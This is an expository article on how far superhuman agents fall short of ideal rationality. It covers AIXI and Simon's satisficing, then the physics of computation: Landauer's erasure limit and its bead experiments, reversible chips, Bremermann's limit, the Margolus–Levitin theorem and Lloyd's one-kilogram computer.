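# Physical limits of computation and how far superhuman agents fall short of ideal rationality

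## Ideal rationality and the physical cost of thinking

The laws of thermodynamics and quantum mechanics limit how much information a given quantity of matter and energy can process in a given time. These physical limits of computation apply to any device that computes. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Ideal rationality is a standard for judging how well an agent thinks and chooses. An ideally rational agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, updates them perfectly on new evidence, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have all used this standard, mostly knowing that nobody meets it.

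Reasoning takes physical resources, so every actual agent is a bounded agent, one whose reasoning has to fit within finite time, memory and energy. This includes the superhuman agents often discussed in debates about advanced AI, meaning agents that outperform the best humans over some stated range of tasks. An agent can be superhuman and still fall short of ideal rationality. Chess engines overtook the best human players decades ago, but newer engines still win matches against older ones, which they could not do if the older ones had played perfectly.

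### What an ideally rational agent would have to do

Logical omniscience means believing everything that follows logically from what one already believes. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so a logically omniscient agent who knew the rules would also know the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most formal models of judgment and decision assume logical omniscience, which is psychologically unrealistic but which theorists have found hard to do without.

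People miss far shorter inferences than that one. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1983), gives the example of penicillin. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming's discovery, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they did not consider that the mold might be releasing something that stops bacteria. Cherniak argues that they had stored the two facts separately, one under laboratory contamination and the other under microbiological theory, and that a person can combine only the few beliefs in short-term memory at once.

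Perfect updating concerns beliefs that come in degrees. The agent attaches a probability to each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' theorem, which for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E reads

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 9 percent of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 891 of the 9,900 who are well, so someone with a positive result has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill. An ideal agent does this calculation without error for every hypothesis it can entertain, each time it learns anything.

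Expected utility connects belief to action. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is simply money, a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero, so the agent prefers the original bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility if they meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank all its options without going in circles, must not value anything infinitely more than anything else, and must not change its ranking of two options when each is combined with the same chance of a third.

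Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of one, so an agent that fully obeys it must be logically omniscient. In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the person must compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

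### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave a single mathematical definition of ideal rationality, which he called AIXI. At each step, the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. If the agent knew the probabilities of its environment's responses, the best policy would be the one with the highest expected total reward, and Hutter says this is unremarkable. But a real agent does not know these probabilities.

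AIXI deals with the difficulty by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, a scheme Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. As observations arrive, AIXI discards the programs that contradict them. To choose an action, it looks ahead through every sequence of actions and responses up to some horizon, averages over the responses using the weights of the remaining programs, and assumes that it will choose the best action at each later turn. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again.

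Hutter assumed unlimited computing resources, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even a nearly optimal version is computable only "in the limit", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. AIXI is therefore best understood as a definition of what a perfect learner and planner would do. That definition depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how short each program is and therefore how much weight it starts with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, notes that with a bad choice of starting weights the agent may never converge on the best behavior.

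Researchers still use ideal rationality as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum that ends in "Universal AI". It places artificial superintelligence, characterized as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, somewhere below that end.

### Simon's objection to "economic man"

The best-known attack on the ideal came from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. His doubts began in the mid-1930s, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department shared the job and agreed on its aims, yet they quarreled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising children's play. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money from one to the other until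 the last dollar did equal good in both. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalled that the managers did not do this because they were intellectually unable to. Nobody had any measure of what a dollar spent on either activity produced.

Simon made the general version of this objection two decades later, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He described the "economic man" of traditional theory as having impressively full knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to find the option he prefers most. Such a chooser must be able to say exactly what could result from each option, attach a value to every possible result, and rank them all consistently. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that in human choices of any complexity these computations "can be, or are in fact, performed". He objected to the assumptions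 about both information and computing power, and the second objection would remain even if the chooser had all the facts.

Simon proposed replacing maximizing with satisficing, in which an agent sets a level that counts as good enough, looks through the options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. The level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. His example is a person selling a house who receives offers day by day and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The optimal minimum price for each day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing optimally. It can be calculated by working backward from the last day, but this requires nearly complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer. A satisficing seller starts with a high minimum price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

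Milton Friedman defended the assumption that businesses maximize. He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, so the assumption does no harm if markets behave as though it were true. Simon disputed this on the evidence, but a remark in his Nobel lecture is more useful here. He observed that people who build decision tools for actual use cannot rely on idealized optimizers, because a tool has to produce a decision from the data at hand, using only calculations that the available machines can perform. The "as if" assumption is therefore adequate for predicting from outside how an agent will choose, but not for building the agent.

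### Why the objection could carry over to machines

Simon was writing mostly about people in offices, but the part of his objection that concerns computing power does not depend on anything specific to people. To choose well, an agent has to work out what would follow from each option. A machine does this by computing. It is a common assumption that brains do too, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) explicitly assumes that the human mind and everything else in nature are computable. Computation is a physical process. The machine has to store intermediate results and change state at each step, every change takes time, and the machine needs energy and somewhere to put its waste heat. With finite amounts of all these, it can take only finitely many steps.

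Cherniak called this the "finitary predicament", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* concludes that if every agent has a body, it is not clear that an ideal agent is even possible. Defenders of the ideal often compare it to the frictionless surface of elementary physics, which is useful even though no real surface is frictionless. But physicists later add the friction back, while philosophers often treat their results about ideal agents as final. AI researchers have met the same problem in practice. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) object in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that an agent who sees all the consequences of its information would exceed what is "physically realizable".

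Simon included machines when he wrote in his Nobel lecture of the "limited computational powers of men and computers." But a pocket calculator and a computer the size of a planet would both have finite resources. Whether the objection has any force against a superhuman machine depends on how large its resources are, so they must be quantified.

### Units

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Anything with two distinguishable states, such as a light switch, can store one. An ordinary text file uses eight bits for each letter. An operation is one elementary logical step, in which a computer typically combines two bits to produce another. A stairway light with a switch at each end performs one, since whether the light is on depends on whether the two switches are in the same position. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on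 numbers that may have a fractional part, such as 3.75 × 12.1. A chip needs many elementary operations for each FLOP, so the two counts are not interchangeable. The graphics chip in a recent phone can perform roughly a trillion FLOPs per second.

Energy is measured in joules. Lifting a small apple by one meter takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second, so an LED bulb that draws about 10 watts uses about 36,000 joules in an hour. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A long stride covers about one meter and a soccer field is about 100 meters long, so they differ by two orders of magnitude. Large numbers are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

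### Three kinds of limit

People who say that a problem is "beyond any computer" may mean different things. They may mean that physics rules out solving it with any machine that anyone could ever build from the matter and energy available. They may mean only that present technology cannot solve it, because chips are too slow or electricity is too expensive. Or they may mean that every known algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a problem) needs too many steps.

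One of Simon's examples separates the three. He estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways. A machine that examined a billion of these every second would need some 32 million years. Better technology that made the machine a thousand times faster would cut this to 32,000 years, which is still far too long for a game. Simon then tried another method on two actual positions. He looked for lines that led to a clearly winning position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped any line that failed. This left fewer than 100 lines to examine. The better algorithm reduced the number by 22 orders of magnitude, with no change in the hardware or the laws of physics, though it finds a good move and does not guarantee the best one.

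The limits also differ in how they change over time. Those set by technology and known algorithms have recently moved fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements have multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades, and that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year over the past decade. Spending on hardware has meanwhile grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give about tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is computation weighted by how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein and colleagues stress that each factor is uncertain.

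Physical limits are fixed, although physicists may have misjudged where they lie. Hutter wrote in 2012 that modern physics severely limits computation, that the computers of the day were very far below those limits, and that engineering difficulties might halt progress well before it reached them. A large gap between machines and the physical limits therefore does not show that anyone will close it. Even computers at those limits could not solve every problem, because some limits on algorithms, such as those on AIXI, are mathematically proven and no amount of hardware removes them.

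This raises the questions of how much reasoning any agent could do with the energy, time and matter it might have, and whether that limit affects the risk from AI.

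## Landauer's principle: the least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out what is now called Landauer's principle: erasing one bit at temperature T releases, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value, such as 0, so that nobody can recover its earlier value. T is in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693.

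### Why erasure releases heat

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. But the laws that govern atoms are one-to-one, meaning that two different starting states of an isolated system always lead to two different final states. If the computer and its surroundings together count as one isolated system, the distinction between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore still exist somewhere in that system after the erasure.

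The minimum heat released by erasing a bit can be found by counting states. Suppose the surroundings can be in any of W microscopic arrangements. The bit has two possible values, so the whole system has 2W possible states. It must still have 2W after the erasure, but the bit now has only one possible value, so the surroundings must have 2W possible arrangements. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, so the entropy of the surroundings rises from k ln W to k ln(2W), an increase of k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. It is larger if the process creates disorder in other ways too.

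Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains Landauer's principle by following the information in a bit that a computer clears. The information either moves to another bit of the computer, where it is still stored, or goes into the untracked motion of molecules, which raises the entropy of the surroundings.

John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. According to Lloyd, this proved false, because only operations that merge different inputs must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and doing it twice restores the original bit, so no information is lost. The machine can take energy from a battery to perform the step and return it afterward. A stairway light with a switch at each end does merge inputs, because someone who sees only that the light is on cannot tell which of two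 switch settings produced it. A computer that keeps such an output and discards the inputs loses one bit and must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. AND and OR gates also merge inputs, and conventional chips consist largely of such gates.

### The size of the minimum

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The minimum energy is proportional to temperature.

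| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum heat per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Liquid nitrogen | 77 K | 7.4 × 10^-22 J | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Liquid helium | 4.2 K | 4.0 × 10^-23 J | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Deep space | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.9 × 10^22 |

Refrigerating a computer does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The refrigerator uses energy to pump heat from the cold chip into the warm room, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy cannot fall. The room must therefore gain at least k ln 2 of entropy per erased bit, so even a perfect refrigerator releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into it, where T is the room's temperature. The total is lower only if the surroundings themselves are colder, as in deep space.

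In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current in a superconductor. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the energy for flipping this bit at about five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C. That is roughly 2 × 10^-22 joules, well below the minimum for erasure at room temperature. But cooling the device also takes energy. Even a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators use much more energy than a perfect one. Amir notes that cooling considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

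### Experimental tests

The heat from erasing a single bit is so small that nobody tested the principle directly for about fifty years. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested it using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimeter wide, floating in water. A laser switched rapidly between two nearby points, creating two "wells" where the bead tended to stay. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left well and 1 when it was in the right. An energy barrier of more than 8 kT separated the wells, high enough that random jolts from water molecules would carry the bead across only about once in 3,000 seconds.

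To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead toward the right, and raised the barrier again. This was meant to leave the bead on the right wherever it had started. They recorded the bead's path with a fast camera and used it to calculate the heat, typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. As they made the push slower and gentler, the average heat fell toward the Landauer limit and leveled off there.

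The erasure was not complete, however, since even a strong push brought the bead into the correct well only about 95 percent of the time. A procedure that sometimes fails leaves some information behind, so its minimum cost is lower. For a success rate r, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)].

This is zero for r = 0.5, when the final position is random and the procedure has erased nothing. It is 0.13 kT for r = 0.75, 0.49 kT for r = 0.95 and the full 0.69 kT for r = 1. Bechhoefer's *Partial erasure of a bit* later reported measurements that agree with this formula.

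In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved full erasure using two wells that existed only in software. A camera located a fluorescent particle in water every hundredth of a second, a computer calculated the force that two real wells would exert on it there, and electrodes applied that force. The team could therefore choose the wells' shape freely and set the barrier at 13 kT, which practically ruled out accidental crossings. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never pushed the particle to one side. The particle ended up in either well at random, so there were still two possible states at the end.

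Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work needed for erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT. The work needed in the control was 0.05 kT, compared with a predicted zero. The control is the more informative result because it shows that the manipulation itself requires almost no work when it does not merge the two states.

Some individual cycles in both experiments fell below the limit because random jolts sometimes push the particle the right way. This doesn't violate the principle, which applies only to the average. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential*, found a case in which even the average was below kT ln 2. They made the two wells different, so the bit's two states were no longer equivalent. If one well is wider, for instance, moving the particle into it gives the particle more room, which reduces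 the work needed to erase the bit. The machine has to do that much extra work when it writes new data and moves the particle back into the narrow well. The figure of kT ln 2 therefore applies to a bit whose two states are equivalent, or to a full cycle of writing and erasing.

Physicists have also extended the tests to quantum systems. The experiments cited in *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) include one with a single atom and a 2025 test on many quantum particles. The 2025 test followed a gas of ultracold atoms after a sudden disturbance, rather than resetting a bit, and compared the entropy change in one part of the gas with the energy that passed to the rest. According to the subtitle of *Quantum vs Classical Erasure*, the two kinds of erasure have "Equal Bounds but Unequal Costs". One reason for the difference is that a quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1. *Counterfactuals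 in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) reports that this property causes extra heat when the erasure must finish in a limited time.

### Why fast or reliable erasure costs more

The bead experiments show why erasing a bit faster takes more energy. Water resists a moving bead with a force proportional to its speed, so moving the bead the same distance in half the time doubles both the force needed and the energy lost to friction. As long as the process is fairly slow, the energy used beyond the Landauer minimum is inversely proportional to the time taken.

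Jun and colleagues measured the excess energy. Their particle needed about 15 seconds to drift unaided from one well to the other, and an erasure that took that long used about 2.1 kT, or three times the minimum. By their formula, getting within 10 percent of the minimum would take about five minutes. Electronic devices are far faster than a bead in water, but each has its own natural timescale, and erasing a bit quickly relative to that timescale also produces extra heat. Physicists are still working out the details for different kinds of memory. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026), for example, deals with a memory that has little friction.

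Reliability takes extra energy mainly because a computer also has to work fast. A memory needs an energy barrier to protect its contents from thermal noise, and the expected time before an accidental flip grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If a barrier of 8 kT protects the glass bead for 3,000 seconds, one of about 20 kT would protect it for ten years. In principle a higher barrier need not waste energy, because a machine that raises and lowers it slowly can recover nearly all the energy it puts in. Ordinary chips switch abruptly and lose that energy as heat.

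The probability that thermal noise overcomes a barrier of energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so keeping errors below one in 10^18 operations requires E to be about 41 kT. A chip that loses this much energy at each operation uses about 60 times the Landauer minimum. Bérut and colleagues put the energy per logic operation in the silicon circuits of 2012 at about 1,000 times the minimum.

### Norton's objections

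John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has disputed the standard proofs of Landauer's principle for more than two decades, at first with John Earman. Jun and colleagues mention such persistent skepticism as a reason experiments were needed.

One of his complaints is that the reasoning is circular. Physicists often use Landauer's principle to explain why Maxwell's demon is impossible. The demon is an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a tiny door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. This would create a temperature difference without any work, violating the second law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, argued that the demon has to record what it sees and must eventually erase its records, and that erasure produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed. But many derivations of Landauer's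 principle assume the second law, so using them to defend that law against the demon is circular.

Bennett conceded in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, though he thought it useful for explaining why the demon fails. James Ladyman and colleagues explicitly assumed the law in their 2007 defense of the principle. Norton's point has some force against using the principle to refute the demon, but it does little to weaken the principle as a limit on computers, because a computer that beat the limit would also break the second law.

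Norton's objection about fluctuations is broader. The usual proofs assume a device the size of a few molecules that moves through perfectly balanced, infinitely slow steps. Norton argues that thermal fluctuations at that scale would push the device backward as often as forward, so it could not reliably finish a step unless something drove it forward, which would create entropy. He calculates that completing a step with 95 percent probability creates about 2.9 k of entropy, more than four times k ln 2, whether or not the step erases anything. If this applied to every step, von Neumann would have been nearly right, though for a different reason.

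The best reply comes from Bennett's earlier work, which describes computers that tolerate the jolts. Such a machine wanders back and forth along the path of its computation, like a molecule in a chemical reaction, while a slight push moves it forward on balance. A weaker push means less heat per step and a slower computation. The machine has to dissipate extra energy only once, to stay at the end when it gets there, and not at every step.

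The bead experiments do not settle the question, because they measured the work done on the particle and deliberately left out the energy used by the laser, camera and computer. Norton's argument is about the energy needed to run the whole apparatus reliably. If he is right, real computers have to release more heat than Landauer calculated. The maximum of 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule at room temperature would still hold, but real computers would have to stay further below it.

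### Computing without erasing

If erasure is the only operation that requires a minimum amount of energy, a computer might avoid using that energy by never erasing. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts that Landauer considered this idea and concluded it would not work. A sum of 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3, so the computer would have to store the numbers behind every sum, and its memory would soon be full.

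In 1973, Bennett found a way to compute without erasing anything. His machine first computes forward, keeping a record of each step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which requires no erasure. Finally, it runs the computation backward, undoing each step until the record is gone and only the input and the copy of the answer remain. Computing in steps that can be undone is called reversible computing.

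The individual steps must be reversible, so an ordinary AND gate can't be used. Lloyd describes a substitute, the Toffoli gate, which takes in three bits and outputs three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two. A second pass through the gate restores all three bits. With suitable inputs, the gate can also perform NOT and copy a bit, and these operations together with AND are enough to build any computation.

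Bennett's method takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, and its record grows with every step. In 1989 he showed how to reduce the memory by repeating some of the work. Suppose a computation has two segments. The machine runs the first and saves the result, runs the second and saves that result, then runs the first backward to clear the intermediate result. This takes three runs, where an ordinary machine would need two. Applying the same procedure to pairs of segments, and then to pairs of pairs, takes 27 runs for eight segments but never requires more than four saved results at a time. Longer computations save proportionally more memory but require more repetition.

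Much of the heat produced by erasure is avoidable. Wolpert and Grochow, in *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, quote Bennett's 2003 distinction between erasing random data and erasing known data. When a machine erases a random bit, its memory loses as much entropy as the surroundings gain, so the total need not rise. The intermediate results of a computation are not random, since they follow from the input. Erasing them raises the entropy of the surroundings without lowering that of the memory. Running the computation backward would also clear them, and doing so has no minimum energy requirement.

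Even a reversible machine must release some heat. It has to erase random errors, which releases kT ln 2 of heat per erroneous bit. It also has to make room for new input. It cannot remove an old observation by running its program backward, because the observation came from outside, so a machine with finite memory must eventually erase something. The heat released is tiny at familiar scales. A device at room temperature that discards a billion bits of old input every second has to release only about three trillionths of a watt.

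Speed is a bigger problem, because a reversible computer gives off more heat the faster it runs. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated the relationship in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine, changing the voltage in a wire heats it, and faster changes heat it more. Earley told the science publication FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed on half the power. This suits AI, whose computations often divide easily among many processors, but the owner has to buy twice as many chips.

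### Reversible chips

Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but these did not save energy in practice, and interest faded as ordinary chips kept improving. The most prominent recent attempt is by Vaire Computing, a London startup that Earley co-founded. Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but noted that nobody had independently verified it.

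In an August 2025 test, Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip changes its voltages gradually, so that energy flows back to the power supply and can be reused in the next operation. It also uses reversible logic. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who worked on the MIT chips as a student, says that neither technique recovers a meaningful amount of energy alone. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, with circuits that add numbers or shift bits along a row.

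A saving of 30 percent leaves a chip far from the Landauer limit. If a conventional circuit uses a thousand times the minimum energy, the heat required by Landauer's principle is about a thousandth of the total, and avoiding that heat alone would make no noticeable difference. Nearly all of Ice River's saving must come from recovering energy that ordinary circuits waste for other reasons. Much of that energy is still left to recover, so the technology has room to improve.

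The experts Science News consulted were impressed but cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, considered Vaire closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because it is slow. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's early chips in 2026 as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire itself says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

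### Erasures, operations and intelligence

Landauer's principle limits how many bits a machine can erase per joule. At room temperature, a machine running on one watt can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second, whatever its design. Conventional computers discard information in most steps, so the principle also limits their operations. It does not limit how many operations a reversible computer could perform per joule, provided the computer runs slowly enough and makes few errors.

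The link to intelligence is even looser, because the number of erasures needed to solve a problem depends on the method. For example, a chess machine using Simon's selective search could find a good move with a tiny fraction of the erasures an exhaustive search would need. A limit on erasures therefore restricts how much conventional computation an agent can do, but does not determine how good its decisions can be.

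Landauer's principle also doesn't limit how fast a computer can run if enough energy is available. The speed limit comes from quantum mechanics and applies to reversible computers too.

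## Bremermann's limit and the most computation that physics allows

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply. Processing a bit means sending it along a channel inside the system, such as from a computer's memory to its arithmetic unit. Some people he told about the limit found it too imprecise, but Bremermann answered that it was important because it held for every design.

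### How Bremermann got his figure

A computer can use information only if something physical represents it, such as a hole in a paper tape. Bremermann considered bits represented by energy. Suppose ΔE is the smallest amount of energy a receiver can detect. A machine with total energy E can then represent the most information by dividing its energy into E/ΔE portions, each of which is present for a 1 and absent for a 0. By Einstein's formula, a machine of mass m has at most energy mc², where c is the speed of light, so it can represent at most mc²/ΔE bits at once.

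Reading the bits takes time, which Bremermann estimated from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. He used the form ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and took it to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE seconds. A machine that reads mc²/ΔE bits in h/ΔE seconds processes mc²/h bits per second. ΔE cancels out, so the result does not depend on the machine's design.

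Bremermann's limit for one kilogram is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, which is the kilogram's energy, mc² (9.0 × 10^16 joules), divided by Planck's constant, h. Bremermann himself gave 2 × 10^50 because he rounded up.

Other physicists criticized the derivation. According to Lloyd, one objection was that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed that energy can be measured precisely in a short time. The relation instead limits how quickly a system can change. If a system's energy is spread over a range ΔE, it needs at least h/4ΔE seconds to move to a fully distinguishable state. Critics also pointed out that different states can have the same energy, so counting energy levels may undercount the messages a receiver can tell apart.

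*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) quotes Landauer on this style of argument. Landauer remarked that a formula such as E = h/t can pass for a fundamental limit when a lunch companion scribbles it on a napkin, but "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Bremermann had labeled his result a conjecture, however, and a better proof later gave a number of about the same size.

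### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Two states of a system are fully distinguishable if a single measurement can always tell them apart. A computer needs such states to represent 0 and 1. The corrected uncertainty relation limits how fast a system can move between them based on the spread of its energy, ΔE. But a system with a tiny chance of having an enormous energy can have a very large spread while its average energy stays modest. If the spread were the only constraint, a computer with little average energy could run arbitrarily fast.

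Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one. This limit holds however widely the system's energy is spread.

The proof is short. A quantum system is generally in a combination of states with definite energies E_0, E_1, E_2 and so on, where E_0 is zero, and it has some probability p_n of being found with energy E_n. Each part of the combination oscillates at its own frequency, E_n/h. The overlap between the system's state at the start and its state at time t is

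S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h).

The overlap starts at 1 and must fall to 0 before the two states are fully distinguishable. Margolus and Levitin used the fact that cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) whenever x is zero or more. Applying this to each term, with x = 2πE_n t/h, and adding the terms up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. Hence t is at least h/4E.

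A system with an even chance of having energy 0 or 2E reaches this limit exactly. It flips to a distinguishable state in h/4E seconds and back in another h/4E. If a system cycles through N distinguishable states at a steady pace, each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E seconds, which is h/4E for two states and approaches h/2E as N grows. One joule can therefore support at most 6 × 10^33 flips per second between two states, or 3 × 10^33 steps per second through a long series of new ones. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit exactly. A system cannot do so if noise gives it some chance of being in any of its possible states.

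The theorem concerns the energy a computer holds, which it does not have to use up. A reversible computer could put a joule into one operation, recover it, and put it into the next.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000, Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform at most 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10^50, operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's limit, although Bremermann counted bits sent and Lloyd counted operations. Operations that take the machine through a long series of new states would run at half Lloyd's maximum rate.

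Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total number of operations a computer can perform per second. A logic gate, the device that performs a single operation, has a maximum speed proportional to its energy. If a computer divides its energy equally among a thousand gates, each can run only a thousandth as fast as a single gate with all the energy, so their combined maximum is the same. Adding chips to an ordinary computer does speed it up, but each chip adds mass and draws more power, and ordinary chips run far below the limit.

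A computer with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of states it needs. Its entropy is k ln W, so the most it can store is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Calculating this exactly for a kilogram of matter in a liter would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has. Lloyd instead supposed that the whole kilogram had turned into light, and estimated about 2 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. Including other kinds of particles would increase the estimate only slightly.

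In Lloyd's formula, the number of bits grows with the fourth root of the volume, so spreading the same energy through 16 liters instead of one would double the memory but leave the number of operations per second unchanged. In one liter, with the memory full, each bit could flip about 10^19 times per second.

Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine. He compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, which no one knows how to control precisely enough to compute with. A real laptop uses billions of electrons to represent each bit, and almost all its energy is in the mass of its atoms, where it is not used for computing. Some small quantum computers already flip bits at the theorem's maximum speed, but only if we count just the tiny energy of the interaction that flips them.

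The limit is lower for a kilogram of ordinary solid matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. The total would be 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Even for this machine, moving information in and out would be slow. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

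### Errors and heat

Even a reversible computer has to erase its errors. Lloyd assumed that the ultimate laptop would radiate them from its surface at the temperature of its memory, so it could remove roughly 10^41 erroneous bits per second. At full speed, the machine would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at this error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concluded that it would need to run more slowly than the theorem allows.

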